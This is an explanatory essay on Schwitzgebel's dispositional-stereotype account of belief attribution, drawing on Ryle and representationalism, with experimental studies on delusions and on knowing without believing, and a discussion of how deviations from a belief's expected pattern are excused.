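# Dispositional stereotypes and the attribution of belief

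## Belief attribution and dispositions

In philosophy of mind, a belief is the attitude a person has when she regards something as true (Mandelbaum and Ballarini, *Belief*, 2025). The term covers everyday facts, such as that Trenton is the capital of New Jersey or that there is a mug on the desk, as well as creeds. A belief attribution is a statement that someone has this attitude towards something, and the attributor is the person who makes the statement. In *A Phenomenal, Dispositional Account of Belief*, Schwitzgebel (2002) argued that to attribute a belief is to compare a person with a dispositional stereotype, the cluster of ways of acting, feeling and thinking that people tend to associate with that belief. On his account, a person believes something if she matches the stereotype closely enough and in the respects that matter.

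Many people fit such patterns only partly. Suppose Ana tells her neighbours the old footbridge near her house is safe. She says it sincerely and without hesitation, and she argues with a neighbour who wants the council to close the bridge. Yet when her small son is with her, she takes the road, which is ten minutes longer. On windy days she grips the rail. When the council closes the bridge for repairs, she does not seem surprised. Someone who has watched all this may know Ana very well and still not know whether to say she believes the bridge is safe. How far can a person depart from the expected pattern and still count as having the belief?

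The answer matters because people use attributions for several purposes. *A Dispositional Approach to Attitudes* (Schwitzgebel 2012) lists praising, blaming, predicting and explaining. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (Schwitzgebel 2006, last revised 2023) illustrates prediction with a contrast from the philosopher Daniel Dennett. The laws of physics are enough to predict a diver's path to the water, and knowledge of how the heart works is enough to predict that a jogger's pulse will rise on a hill. Neither helps much in predicting the behavior of Heddy, who is boarding up her windows, making phone calls and buying provisions. An observer who attributes to her the belief that a hurricane may be coming, along with some ordinary desires, can see a pattern in her activities, explain them and predict what she will do next.

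Belief attribution works because, as Schwitzgebel points out, people who have some of the dispositions in a stereotype tend to have many of the others, so someone who has seen a few can infer the rest. A neighbour who hears Ana say the bridge is safe will expect her to walk her son across it. That inference is reasonable, but in her case it is wrong. Talk of belief would have little use if most people were like Ana on most subjects.

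People also use attributions to hold each other to account. In Schwitzgebel's example, a spouse who complains that the other does not value their marriage enough is complaining that the other fails to live in a certain way, whatever the other sincerely says. Ana is open to a similar complaint if she recommends the bridge to another parent but keeps her own child off it.

### What a disposition is

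A disposition is a property that Schwitzgebel expresses as a conditional: if a certain condition holds, the object will enter or remain in a certain state, or at least probably will. Salt is soluble, for example, because it is apt to dissolve when it is in water. Being in water is the condition, entering the water is the trigger that brings the condition about, and dissolving is the manifestation. People have dispositions too, and some are short-lived. Carlos is disposed today to get angry if his car doesn't start, because he would probably get angry if that happened today.

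Philosophers disagree about exactly how a disposition relates to its conditional. Schwitzgebel takes no side and uses the rule of thumb that an object has the disposition if and only if the conditional is true of it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy pairs "soluble" at a given time with "would dissolve if put into water" at that time. Because this conditional concerns what would happen, it can be true of salt that never leaves its jar.

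A disposition can exist without being manifested. "Salt dissolves in water" is true even when no salt is dissolving anywhere, and, in another example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, "Corina runs a six-minute mile" is true while Corina is asleep. For these statements to be true, there must be conditions under which the salt would dissolve and Corina would run the mile. Likewise, people correctly say that a sleeping woman believes Lincoln was a great president, even though she isn't thinking about him.

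Someone who attributes a belief can observe only a few of its manifestations, but the attribution also covers what the believer would do, feel and conclude in circumstances that may never arise. Two neighbours who have seen Ana make the same crossings of the bridge could still disagree about whether she would cross it in a storm, or let her son cross alone when he is older. Silence is also weak evidence, because a woman who has never mentioned the bridge may be fully disposed to say it is safe if asked. Even a failure to act as expected need not count against a belief, since dispositions manifest only when other conditions are normal.

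### Ryle's skater

Schwitzgebel built on the work of the Oxford philosopher Gilbert Ryle, who argued in *The Concept of Mind* (1949) that many of the words we use to describe people are dispositional. Ryle noticed that some of these words lead a hearer to expect a wider range of actions than others. Calling a man a cigarette-smoker predicts roughly one sort of action, while calling him greedy predicts many. "Believe" is like "greedy", and Ryle thought that philosophers had missed this. He compared believing to being a solicitor. Nobody catches a solicitor "solicitoring"; he drafts wills, defends clients and witnesses signatures. A theorist who insisted that the profession must have one activity of its own would have to suppose that the solicitor performs it behind locked doors. In Ryle's view, philosophers had similarly assumed that there must be a single act or state of believing and, because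 they never found one in public, located it inside the believer.

Ryle describes a belief by listing what the believer tends to do. A man who believes that the ice is dangerously thin tells himself and others so without hesitation, agrees when other people say it, objects when they deny it, and draws consequences from it. He also tends to shudder, skate carefully, warn others off the ice, and "dwell in imagination on possible disasters". For Ryle, the items on this list belong together because they share a subject matter. Descriptions of the shudder, the warning and the inference would all include the words "thin ice".

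Ryle also held that statements about someone's dispositions serve as "inference-tickets", which entitle us to infer some facts about a person from others. If we know that John Doe knows French and that he read a telegram in French, we can infer that he understood it. Nobody withdraws the claim that Doe knows French because he failed to answer a question in French while drunk, asleep or in a panic. Ryle held that the phrase is vague and, for most purposes, "none the less useful for being vague". If we can still attribute the belief to Ana even though she grips the rail, that attribution would be vague in the same tolerable way.

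Most readers have taken Ryle for a philosophical behaviourist, someone who thinks that statements about minds reduce to statements about actual and possible behaviour. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gilbert Ryle* rejects the label, partly because Ryle did not share the view of philosophy as a search for definitions, which encourages that reading. Schwitzgebel is more cautious and calls the case ambiguous. He grants that Ryle stresses behaviour and sometimes seems to suggest that inner experience could be left out entirely. But Ryle also admits silent conversations with oneself that no one else could overhear, and tunes running through one's head. Stuart Hampshire, reviewing the book in 1950, had already noted an "ambiguity of purpose" about whether claims about mental life were to reduce entirely to claims about behaviour.

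Read with this in mind, Ryle's skating passage includes more than behaviour. Warning people and skating warily are behaviour, but drawing consequences is a change in what the skater thinks, which he may never voice. Imagining disasters and having "certain feelings" are experiences. Schwitzgebel concludes, "perhaps a bit optimistically" as he admits, that Ryle was the first advocate, though a wavering one, of the kind of account he himself defends. The list supports him, but it does not settle whether Ryle would have accepted the feelings as feelings or explained them in terms of further behaviour, so the hedge is justified on that point.

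### A narrower question than the behaviourists'

Earlier dispositional accounts of belief were mostly meant to show that all talk of beliefs could, at least in principle, be translated into talk of something their proponents found less suspect, such as visible behaviour or physical states. Roderick Chisholm raised the best-known difficulty for this in 1957. Suppose Geronimo believes that his aunt will arrive at the railway terminal in twenty-five minutes. The obvious translation into behaviour is that he will go to the terminal. But he will go only if he wants to pick her up and his beliefs about how to get there are not too confused. If the translation includes these conditions, it mentions a desire and several more beliefs, which it was meant to eliminate. If it omits them, it is false of anyone who shares Geronimo's belief but does not want to meet the aunt.

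Schwitzgebel fully accepts the objection but denies that it applies to his account, because he is not attempting the translation. He asks the narrower question of when an attributor can say that a particular person believes a particular thing. The answer can mention her other beliefs and desires, which would be circular only if he aimed to dispense with talk of belief as a whole. He can therefore say that someone who believes the footbridge is safe will take her son across it if she wants to get home quickly and thinks the bridge is the shorter way. Giving up the reduction also lets him treat experience on equal terms with behaviour. The surprise Ana would feel can count towards what she believes, as can the surprise she would show.

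According to Moore and Botterill (2023), in *Why beliefs are not dispositional stereotypes*, Schwitzgebel adjusted older dispositionalism in two ways. He added experiences and thoughts to overt behaviour among the manifestations of a belief, and he softened the account by introducing stereotypes. Moore and Botterill think neither adjustment succeeds.

From the 1960s to the 1980s, one of the main reasons philosophers wanted a theory of belief was to defend physicalism, the view that everything, including the mind, is wholly physical. An account that explains one belief partly by reference to other mental states is consistent with physicalism but, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy concedes, does little to advance it. Answering the narrower question will therefore disappoint philosophers who want to defend physicalism, but this limitation doesn't affect an attributor who wants to know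 what to say about Ana.

Schwitzgebel acknowledges that his project is modest. He describes it as explication, Rudolf Carnap's term for replacing a somewhat confused everyday concept with a related one that is more precise and useful. He thinks asking whether his account captures what belief really is makes no more sense than insisting that an ace is really the highest card, whatever the game. He expects other accounts to serve better for some purposes and offers his own as a supplement to them.

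### Surface and depth

In his 2012 paper, Schwitzgebel described the difference between his account and its competitors in more general terms. An account of a property is superficial, relative to a class of surface phenomena, if it identifies having the property with a pattern in those phenomena. It is deep if it identifies having the property with something else that explains or causes the pattern.

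Schwitzgebel illustrates the difference between superficial and deep accounts with the example of being a cat. On a superficial account, a cat is anything with enough of the features that people can currently observe without a microscope, which might include four legs, fur, a heart and kidneys, and a tendency to chase and eat smaller animals. On a deep account, a cat is anything with whatever underlies those features, perhaps a certain DNA structure or evolutionary history. The two kinds of account normally pick out the same animals, but they can differ in unusual cases. Suppose disordered matter came together by chance into a molecule-for-molecule duplicate of a cat. The duplicate would be a cat on the superficial account, but not on a deep account that requires the right ancestry, because it has no ancestors. It would presumably be a cat on a deep account that requires only the right DNA.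 Schwitzgebel thinks it may be useful to have both kinds of account, and he denies that deep ones are always better or more scientific.

Schwitzgebel does not mean "superficial" as a criticism. For him, the surface of a belief is everything that people ordinarily recognise as characteristic of having it, including private experience and trains of thought, while brain states and hidden mental mechanisms lie below the surface.

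The counterpart of the freak cat is Rudolfo, an alien in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. He steps out of a spacecraft, settles in the United States, and becomes a tax lawyer, a football fan and a Democratic Party activist. Although nobody knows what is inside his head, it seems natural to say he believes that a field goal is worth three points. The story describes only Rudolfo's behaviour, which would be enough for a behaviourist. Someone who follows Schwitzgebel would also want to know whether Rudolfo feels anything when a kick misses.

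The main rival to this approach is representationalism, a deep account of belief. Schwitzgebel's *Dispositionalism, Yay! Representationalism, Boo!* defines it as the view that a person believes something when the right kind of representational content plays the right kind of causal role in her cognition. According to representationalists, someone who reads that garden snails are hermaphrodites stores a representation of that fact and can later retrieve it to answer a question or draw a conclusion. Most contemporary philosophers of mind probably accept most of this account.

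A representationalist can accept every observation about the bridge, the road and the rail and still wonder whether Ana has stored the claim that the bridge is safe, the claim that it is dangerous, or both. For Schwitzgebel, a complete description of her relevant dispositions, including how she would act, feel and reason in situations she has never faced, leaves nothing more to discover about what she believes.

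## What a dispositional stereotype contains

Someone with a complete description of Ana's dispositions would still need a pattern to compare it with before saying what she believes. For Schwitzgebel that pattern is a stereotype, a notion he adapts from the philosopher Hilary Putnam. A stereotype is a cluster of properties that people are apt to associate with a thing, a class of things or a property. The stereotype of a tiger, for example, includes stripes and four legs. A three-legged tiger is still a tiger, but it isn't a stereotypical one.

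Putnam (1970), in *Is Semantics Possible?*, argued that nobody can define a natural-kind term such as "lemon" by listing properties like yellow colour, tart taste and a certain kind of peel, because a lemon that stays green through some abnormality is still a lemon. So for Putnam, having the stereotypical properties is not what makes something a lemon. Schwitzgebel borrows the idea of a loose cluster of properties, but on his account, matching the stereotype for a belief closely enough is all there is to having that belief.

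A dispositional stereotype is a stereotype whose elements are dispositions. The stereotype for being hot-tempered, for example, includes dispositions to respond angrily to minor provocations, to cool off slowly after a fight, and to feel and express frustration quickly when thwarted.

### Beer in the fridge

Schwitzgebel's main example is the belief that there is beer in the fridge. Some of the dispositions that go with it are behavioural. The believer will say "There's beer in my fridge" in appropriate circumstances, look in the fridge if she wants a beer, and readily offer one to a thirsty guest.

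Other dispositions are phenomenal, meaning they manifest in conscious experience. She is apt to say the same sentence silently to herself, and to feel surprise if she opens the fridge and finds no beer. The silent sentence, unlike the spoken one, counts as phenomenal because it is inner speech that nobody else could hear.

Cognitive dispositions manifest in mental states that a description of experience alone does not fully capture. Someone who believes that there is beer in the fridge is disposed to draw the conclusions that this belief entails, for example that there is something in the fridge and that there is beer in the house. She might come to take it for granted that there is beer in the house without any particular experience of concluding it. She is also disposed to acquire desires and habits that fit the belief.

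Some dispositions combine behaviour and feeling. If the beer unexpectedly seems to have run out, she may search anxiously through the fridge. Schwitzgebel treats this as a hybrid that may not be separable into behaviour and feeling, since the anxiety is part of how she searches.

In Ana's case, most of what fits the belief that the footbridge is safe is speech, such as her reassurances and her argument with the neighbour. Taking the longer road with her son is behaviour that doesn't fit, and she apparently lacks an experience that would fit, surprise when the council closes the bridge. If she grips the rail nervously, that doesn't fit either, and is probably a hybrid of behaviour and experience.

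### An open list with a centre

Nobody could finish the list for the beer belief. The believer would also, for example, be puzzled by a housemate who came home with more beer because "we're out". For Schwitzgebel, the stereotype therefore consists of the dispositions people are *apt* to associate with the belief if the question comes up, whether or not anyone has consciously linked each one with it. He notes that the same is true of being smart. Anyone can begin a list of how smart people think and act, but completing it without circularity seems impossible.

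This also allows for stereotypes that nobody has ever used. Perhaps no one has considered believing that Ed's bowling ball is stuffed with custard, but people can still work out what such a believer would be like, and would presumably expect her to be alarmed when Ed prepares to bowl. In his 2012 paper, Schwitzgebel gives the example of a nerdish love of squids. Someone with this love would put squid pictures in conspicuous places and feel passionately about how squids compare with octopuses. He adds that people may not be able to state some elements of a stereotype in the abstract, and may reveal them only when judging particular cases. This is one reason he thinks clever thought experiments are useful.

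People also differ over which properties belong in the cluster, as they would over the typical features of a chair. Some properties are central, and most people would agree on them, while others are marginal. Strictly speaking, there is no single stereotype for each belief, although for simplicity Schwitzgebel writes as if there were.

### The matching rule

Schwitzgebel's 2002 rule is that a person believes something if and only if she matches the stereotype for that belief "to an appropriate degree and in appropriate respects". Someone with every disposition in the stereotype always counts as a believer, and someone with none of them never does. Between these extremes, it is more appropriate to say that a person has the belief when she has more of the dispositions and when those she has are more central. Whoever attributes the belief judges what degree and which respects are appropriate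 on a given occasion.

So no single disposition is necessary or sufficient for any belief. The most plausible candidate for a sufficient one is inner assent, as when a woman says to herself "the bridge is safe" and sincerely feels that this is right. Schwitzgebel concedes that this disposition comes close to being sufficient, but he gives two kinds of counterexample. People sometimes feel assent to a sentence they don't understand, as a pupil might who agrees wholeheartedly that inflation erodes real wages without knowing what real wages are. People can also feel assent when they are deceiving themselves. In both cases the assent is genuine, but many of the inferences, expectations and actions that usually accompany it are missing.

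Assent is not necessary either. The 2012 paper describes a man who believes that he is God's gift to women. He may never say so, even to himself, and if he is an atheist he could not literally accept it. But he takes his attractiveness for granted, carries himself with a certain sexual arrogance and expects women to welcome his advances. When a woman rebuffs him, he is more likely to rationalise the rebuff or quickly forget it than to feel surprised, because repeated surprise might eventually correct him. Schwitzgebel argues that people who attribute this belief to the man are loosely describing a recognisable type of person. He finds it misleading to suppose that the man has stored the sentence "I am God's gift to women" for use in his reasoning.

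The example lies on the border between belief and personality, and Schwitzgebel uses it to support a comparison he makes in both papers. Being extraverted is plausibly just matching a stereotype well enough, by enjoying parties and meeting new people, talking a lot, taking the lead in social situations, and so on. He thinks attitudes have the same structure. If they do, some cases should be hard to classify as either attitudes or traits, and many seem to be, such as wanting constant attention, loving children and being unconcerned about the future. These cases would create a classification problem if attitudes and traits were entirely different psychological structures.

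The comparison shows that people routinely use a loose standard of this kind, but it supports the account only modestly. A representationalist could reply that "loving children" is a loose label for a bundle of stored attitudes and habits, and that the borderline cases come from the looseness of the label. The comparison also will not persuade anyone who thinks that extraversion is an underlying feature of the brain that causes people to enjoy parties.

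The 2012 version of the rule covers attitudes in general, not just belief, and adds a second clause, that some attitudes require conditions beyond dispositions. For example, nobody can know something false, whatever her dispositions. Perhaps nobody can believe that the ocean is made of water without having had some causal contact with water. Schwitzgebel offers the clause as a concession but suspects that dispositions can often account for such cases without it. Knowing something might involve a capacity to act in ways sensitive to its truth, which a person could not have if it were false.

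### Whose stereotype

If different people associate different dispositions with a belief, an attributor needs to know whose associations set the standard. Schwitzgebel's default is the judgements of "our well-educated English-speaking peers", but he thinks a narrower group will often be more appropriate for new or specialised attitudes and traits. When psychologists first introduced the word "narcissistic", most people had no stereotype for it, so the relevant judgements were those of people who knew the term. Similarly, philosophers can recognise a hard-nosed reductive materialist more reliably than non-philosophers, so their judgements are the relevant ones for that trait.

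Stereotypes can also be inaccurate. People may regard lack of verbal wit as characteristic of fashion models even if most models are witty, and the stereotype of the tiger would be partly inaccurate if it placed tigers in African jungles. In these cases we can find out independently who is a model and which animals are tigers. It is less obvious what a mistake about belief would be, because matching the stereotype is supposed to make someone a believer. Schwitzgebel defines a stereotype as accurate if most of the things it applies to have most of its properties. This suggests that an element of a belief stereotype would be inaccurate if most people who matched the rest of the pattern lacked it. Suppose people expect anyone who believes in an afterlife to be calm at funerals, but most people who otherwise fit the belief are not calm. Calmness would remain part of the stereotype as long as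 people regarded it as characteristic, but it would be a poor indicator of the rest of the pattern.

The standard is vague in several ways. The list of dispositions is endless, their weight varies from person to person, the relevant group can change, and the rule does not fix how much matching is enough. A person may also have a disposition only to some extent. Schwitzgebel accepts this vagueness and argues that it is harmless, even helpful. A loose standard can still be useful if people agree about its central features. People agree well enough on the central features of chairs to agree about which chairs are typical, and they find it useful to call each other reliable or tenacious by standards that are just as loose.

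That reply depends on an empirical claim. If attributors disagreed about whether speech or conduct is more central to belief, they would disagree about Ana even if they knew everything about her. Philosophers have asked people with no training in philosophy questions of this sort.

### Words against actions

In *When Words Speak Louder Than Actions*, Rose, Buckwalter and Turri (2014) studied judgements about the Capgras delusion, a rare disorder in which a patient insists that an impostor has replaced someone close to him. Patients typically go on living with the supposed impostor and do not call the police. Many philosophers, including Schwitzgebel, had concluded that such delusions are at best imperfect examples of belief.

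In the first of five experiments, 121 people in the United States read about Don, who suffers a brain injury in a car accident and afterwards tells everyone that his wife, Katherine, is an impostor. In one version he still eats with her and shares her bed, and in the other he refuses to. Between 90 and 100 per cent of each group said that Don believed, or at least on some level thought, that Katherine was an impostor. His actions made no significant difference to their answers.

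The second experiment, with 202 people, kept Don's affectionate behaviour the same and varied how often he called Katherine an impostor. Participants rated statements about him from −3 (strongly disagree) to +3 (strongly agree). When he said it only once, they tended to deny that he believed she was an impostor (a mean of −0.76) and to agree that he believed she was his wife (0.88). When he said it every day, they agreed that he believed she was an impostor (1.54) and were undecided whether he believed she was his wife (−0.35, not reliably different from zero).

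Rose and colleagues also checked whether participants chose belief only because they had no better option. In a fourth experiment, 63 per cent of those who had to choose said that Don "actually believes" Katherine is an impostor, and 37 per cent said that he "just imagines" it. A fifth experiment compared a man with a psychiatric disorder to a man with a passion for mystery novels, each of whom tells his boss that the boss is a foreign spy. When the men said this daily instead of once, ratings on a seven-point scale rose from 3.53 to 5.43 for the first man and from 3.37 to 4.27 for the second. Participants took about as long to answer in either case, which counts against the idea that they attributed delusional beliefs reluctantly.

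They conclude that repeated assertion is itself stereotypical of belief, and that philosophers should revise their picture of the stereotype. The first claim is well supported. Schwitzgebel cannot easily dismiss it as a popular mistake, because on his account a stereotype typically comes from what ordinary people regard as characteristic. But the results do not conflict with the matching rule, which does not require any particular kind of action. Conduct also had some influence. When Don spoke only once, participants attributed the belief that fit his behaviour, although some may have assumed that he had changed his mind. And because the story describes almost nothing of what Don feels or infers, the experiments compare only two parts of the stereotype.

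In *Behavioral Circumscription and the Folk Psychology of Belief*, Rose, Machery and colleagues repeated the comparison with a much larger sample, giving versions of Don's story in 17 languages to 5,788 people in 22 countries. Among those who passed a comprehension check, 91 per cent said that Don believed his wife was an impostor when he acted accordingly, and 80 per cent said so when he didn't. In two of the 26 samples, from Iran and from Guangzhou in China, the share of people who attributed the belief in the mismatched version was not reliably above half.

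To explain the pattern, Rose and colleagues propose that people look first at sincere assertion and consider other behaviour only when there is no assertion or its sincerity is unclear. The high rates fit this proposal, but the 11-point drop does not, because people who strictly followed the rule would ignore Don's behaviour. In Guangzhou the drop was 34 points. Rose and colleagues allow that a minority may not follow the rule, and that the size of this minority may vary with culture and language. A simpler reading is that most people, at least in this story, give a great deal of weight to assertion and a little to other behaviour.

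### Knowing without believing

A study designed for another purpose provides evidence that belief depends on more than assertion. Most philosophers hold that nobody can know something without believing it. Myers-Schulz and Schwitzgebel (2011), in *Knowing That P Without Believing That P*, doubted that this was obvious and wrote five scenarios in which a person seems to know something but does not clearly believe it. They asked each participant, a passer-by at the University of Wisconsin at Madison, to read one scenario and say either whether the person in it knew something or whether she believed it. Thirty people answered each version.

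| Scenario | "Knows" | "Believes" |
|---|---|---|
| Kate has studied the year of Queen Elizabeth's death, panics in the exam and writes the right year as a guess | 87% | 37% |
| Ben has read that a bridge is closed but, absorbed in music, drives his usual route towards it | 67% | 50% |
| Juliet affirms that her athletic students are as capable as the others but treats them as less intelligent | 63% | 23% |
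| Jamie has just seen a film about creatures hatching in taps and shouts when a friend turns one on | 83% | 30% |
| Tim has ample evidence that his wife is having an affair and vehemently denies it | 87% | 67% |

Overall, 77 per cent attributed knowledge and 41 per cent attributed belief. The difference was statistically significant for Kate, Juliet and Jamie individually. When Kate wrote the wrong year, and so could not know it, only 27 per cent said that she believed it. This suggests that people did not avoid "believes" only because "knows" would tell a listener more.

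Myers-Schulz and Schwitzgebel suggest that knowing is a capacity and believing is a tendency, a distinction they take from Ryle. Juliet has good evidence about her athletes and could act on it, but she doesn't tend to, so people hesitate to say that she believes what it shows. If this is right, ordinary people expect a believer to be fairly consistent across situations, which is roughly what Schwitzgebel's rule requires.

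The results for Juliet are hard to reconcile with those for Don. Juliet openly affirms that athletes are equally capable, and Don openly affirms that his wife is an impostor, but each acts as if the opposite were true. Yet fewer than a quarter of respondents said that Juliet believed what she professes, while at least nine in ten participants in Don's first experiment said that he did. Tim's case creates a similar problem, because two thirds said he believed that his wife was cheating, although he denies it to his friends and to himself. Defenders of the dictionary ordering could reply that Tim's denials don't seem fully sincere, since he makes them "a little too vehemently", but it would be harder for them to say that about Juliet.

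The samples are small, so each percentage for Juliet and the others could be off by 12 to 18 points, and the two sets of participants differed. Still, the gap between Juliet and Don is too large to be explained by chance alone. It may exist because Juliet's story contains more of the stereotype. Readers learn that she is surprised when an athlete writes the best essay, and that she misses the intelligence in athletes' questions. They learn where Don eats and sleeps but not whether he feels at ease with Katherine. An experiment that added Don's feelings and expectations to his story would test this explanation.

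Murray, Sytsma and Livengood (2013), in *God Knows (but Does God Believe?)*, ran four further studies and agreed that philosophers should not simply assume that knowledge entails belief. But they argue that the distinction between capacity and tendency fails to explain their results. They propose instead a conviction account, on which belief requires mental assent but knowledge does not. This account fits the case of Kate, who thinks she is only guessing, better than that of Tim, whom most people credited with a belief that he rejects whenever it occurs to him. If correct, the account would also make assent necessary for belief, contrary to Schwitzgebel's claim that no single disposition is necessary.

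Some of the disagreement may come from the word "belief" itself. Buckwalter, Rose and Turri (2013), in *Belief through Thick and Thin*, describe a legislator, Michael, who knows all the reasons an aid bill is important but does not support it or vote for it. They find it natural to say that on a purely intellectual level he believes the bill is important, but on a practical level he doesn't. In their terms, thin belief is little more than storing a claim as information. Thick belief involves more, such as endorsing the claim emotionally or acting on it. A philosopher who thinks knowledge entails belief can therefore reply that the passers-by in Madison were denying that Juliet had thick belief, and that knowledge requires only thin belief.

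The distinction also shows up in Don's case. When participants had to choose between belief and imagination, 90 per cent chose belief when the wording was that he "at least on some level thinks" Katherine is an impostor, compared with 63 per cent when it was "actually believes". In a third experiment, with 55 participants, the same people tended to agree both that Don thought she was an impostor and that he thought she was his wife. When the question used "believes", they agreed only with the first. Someone who says that Ana "thinks on some level" that the bridge is safe may therefore be comparing her with a less demanding stereotype than someone who says that she believes it.

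## When a deviation is excused

Believers will often fail to do what a stereotype leads people to expect, whichever stereotype the attributor has in mind. Ana, for example, takes the long way round instead of the footbridge when her son is with her. If he is in a pushchair and the bridge has steps at both ends, her detour is no reason to doubt that she believes the bridge is safe. The detour may be a reason for doubt if he walks perfectly well and she can't say why she avoids the bridge. An attributor has to distinguish failures that count against the belief from those that don't, and Schwitzgebel accepts that his account is plausible only if it allows for the second kind.

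### All else being equal

Nearly every statement about a disposition carries the unstated condition *ceteris paribus* ("all else being equal"). Many generalisations outside psychology carry it too. Traffic on the Los Angeles freeways slows down at around five o'clock on weekdays, but not on a public holiday, during a foreign invasion or after a freak snowstorm has closed the roads. In an example that Schwitzgebel borrows from the philosopher Jerry Fodor, rivers erode their outer bank at a bend, unless the water has frozen or the bank is made of something that cannot erode. People still rely on such generalisations, as commuters do when they plan around the rush hour, even though nobody could list every exception in advance.

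The dispositions in a belief stereotype also have conditions that people leave unsaid. In Schwitzgebel's running example, Joe believes that there is beer in his fridge and is disposed to agree when someone says so. The explicit condition is that someone makes the remark. The tacit conditions are that Joe hears it, understands the language, has not decided to lie or dodge the subject, and is physically able to show that he agrees.

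A failure can be common and still fall under the proviso. In his 2012 paper, Schwitzgebel considers someone who is disposed to interpret his colleagues' remarks charitably but doesn't do so when he is asleep or in a foul mood. This person may fail to do so on most actual occasions and still have the disposition, because it concerns what he would do across a range of normal conditions, and "normal" here cannot simply mean "usual".

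Behaviour is easier to prevent than experience. It is easy to imagine that Joe doesn't offer anyone a beer because a well-armed sociopath has forbidden it. It is much harder to imagine that Joe fully believes there is beer in the fridge, opens it, notices that the beer is gone and feels no surprise, although Schwitzgebel doesn't rule this out. For the same reason, if Ana really felt no surprise when the council closed the bridge, that may be harder to excuse than her detour.

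### Joe and the thirsty guest

Schwitzgebel doesn't provide a checklist, but his discussion suggests four questions for an attributor to ask:

1. Did the explicit condition hold? If no guest is thirsty, Joe has not failed to offer anyone a beer.
2. Did the expected manifestation fail to occur? If it did, although the explicit condition held, Joe has deviated from the stereotype.
3. Did a tacit condition fail to hold, or did something interfere that is consistent with his having the disposition?
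4. Is the failure confined to a narrow range of circumstances, or does it make other failures likely?

Suppose a thirsty guest asks Joe whether he has any beer, and Joe neither offers one nor says that he has some. He has deviated from the stereotype. Whether the deviation is excused depends on why he deviated and on what else he is likely to do.

Joe may keep quiet because he is stingy and doesn't want to share. If so, once the visitor has gone he will act, think and feel like anyone else who believes there is beer in the fridge. Stinginess explains his silence only if he has that belief, since he would have nothing to protect if he thought the fridge was empty, so the silence doesn't cast doubt on the belief.

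In another version, a hair-trigger bomb will go off if Joe speaks. Schwitzgebel thinks people normally excuse a failure if only something outside the person kept the disposition from manifesting. They also excuse Joe if the guest asks in a language he doesn't know, because he would answer properly if the guest switched to English.

A blackout is slightly different because Joe, while unconscious, does nothing that the stereotype would lead anyone to expect. In one respect, then, his failure is almost as wide as it could be. An attributor can treat the failure as contained only by regarding the blackout itself as a narrow circumstance. That is reasonable if Joe faints for a few seconds, but less obviously so if he is in a coma for years.

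Now suppose that Joe says no, he is out of beer. He has understood the question, he isn't lying, and nothing outside him accounts for his answer. It is natural to conclude that he doesn't realise there is beer in the fridge. His denial also makes other failures likely. He will probably not go to the fridge when he wants a beer, and he may buy more on the way home.

The case is hardest to classify when Joe knows that his fridge is packed with Budweiser but doesn't think Budweiser is a type of beer. He tells the guest that he has no beer, yet he would happily fetch a Budweiser if the guest asked for one by name. His ignorance explains the denial but only partly excuses it, because he will go wrong whenever an answer, a plan or an inference depends on the bottles being beer. Some philosophers would say that Joe believes *of* a certain type of beer that it is in his fridge (a *de re* belief)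 but does not believe *that* there is beer in his fridge (a *de dicto* belief). Schwitzgebel finds this distinction questionable and prefers to call the case vague. He thinks distraction and apparent mistakes in reasoning are also only partial excuses.

A fully excused deviation, in Schwitzgebel's words, "counts not at all against" describing the person as having the belief. The stingy Joe is therefore not a borderline believer, and his silence doesn't show that he believes any less firmly than a generous man would.

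What counts as an excuse also depends on why someone is interested in the disposition. If Joe cannot form the sounds in "There is a beer in my fridge", his silence doesn't count against his believing that there is one. But a doctor who asks him to say the sentence to test his tongue would not excuse the silence, because she wants to know whether he can form the sounds.

### Why containment is not a separate rule

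In the clear cases, people excuse Joe when his failure is contained but not when it is likely to spread. Schwitzgebel considers the principle these cases suggest, that a deviation is excused whenever it is contained, and decides that it adds nothing of substance.

His argument concerns all generalisations. People reject a generalisation when the exceptions undermine their reasons for thinking that it holds widely, or approximately, or at least in ideal circumstances, but add a proviso when an exception leaves it broadly right. So a rule that excuses any deviation that leaves the generalisation broadly right only states what people already meant by the proviso. An attributor who adopted the rule would still have to judge whether Joe's silence threatens the claim that he is disposed to talk about his beer.

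According to Schwitzgebel, that judgement depends partly on the empirical question of how widely the pattern is likely to break down, given that this failure has occurred. It also depends on how much the circumstances in which it breaks down matter. People can tolerate a loose generalisation if the exceptions are marginal or another generalisation covers them, but sometimes they will insist on a stricter one.

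Ana's case shows why an attributor needs to consider both how widely a deviation spreads and how much it matters. Suppose she avoids the bridge only when her son is with her. That range of circumstances is narrow, perhaps no wider than the one in which Joe is stingy. Yet few people would excuse her for that reason alone, because whether to take a child across is one of the main things anyone wants to know about a bridge. If she avoided it only on Friday the thirteenth, almost everyone would excuse her, because that deviation is also narrow but matters less.

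Schwitzgebel doubts that any set of explicit rules could guide these judgements as well as a practised grasp of the subject does. He points out that even the most robust scientific theories lack such rules, and that philosophers of science have learned not to try to write out every proviso. The comparison only partly supports him. Someone who studies rivers can explain why ice stops erosion without first deciding whether the generalisation about riverbanks is true, but everyday psychology is both the source of the stereotype and the only basis for excusing Joe.

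### Could a few conditions cover the exceptions?

Båve, in *Semantic Dispositionalism Without Exceptions*, is more optimistic about explicit conditions. He describes a dilemma for anyone who defines a mental state by its dispositions. If the definition lists every possible interference, it becomes intolerably long and perhaps infinite. If it says only "in normal circumstances", the phrase is hard to explain without making the definition false or trivial. Some philosophers accept such phrases in science but not in an account of what it is to have a concept. Båve tries to avoid the dilemma by omitting the phrase and using very few conditions.

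His example is the concept *and*. Someone who has this concept, he proposes, would make certain very simple inferences, such as from "snow is white and grass is green" to "snow is white", or from the two separate claims to the combined one. She would make them immediately if she met two conditions:

- she considers the inference for an appropriate amount of time;
- she has no motivating reason against making it.

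A motivating reason is one that actually moves a person, whether or not it is a good one. The second condition therefore covers a logician whose unusual theory leads her to reject the inference, a person so sure the conclusion is false that she would rather give up a premise, and a drinker who no longer trusts her own reasoning. The first condition covers sentences too long for anyone to hold in mind, because nobody can consider an inference without being able to entertain its premises and conclusion. Båve thinks tiredness and confusion don't need a separate condition, because the inferences are so easy that anyone alert enough to consider one will be alert enough to make it.

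That leaves failures with no psychological explanation, such as a neuron that doesn't fire. To allow for these, Båve requires only that the conditional be true of her *sufficiently often* over a long enough period. Båve decides against adding "if her brain is working properly", because in this context working properly could only mean making the inferences, and the definition would become trivial. Schwitzgebel rejects containment as a separate rule for much the same reason.

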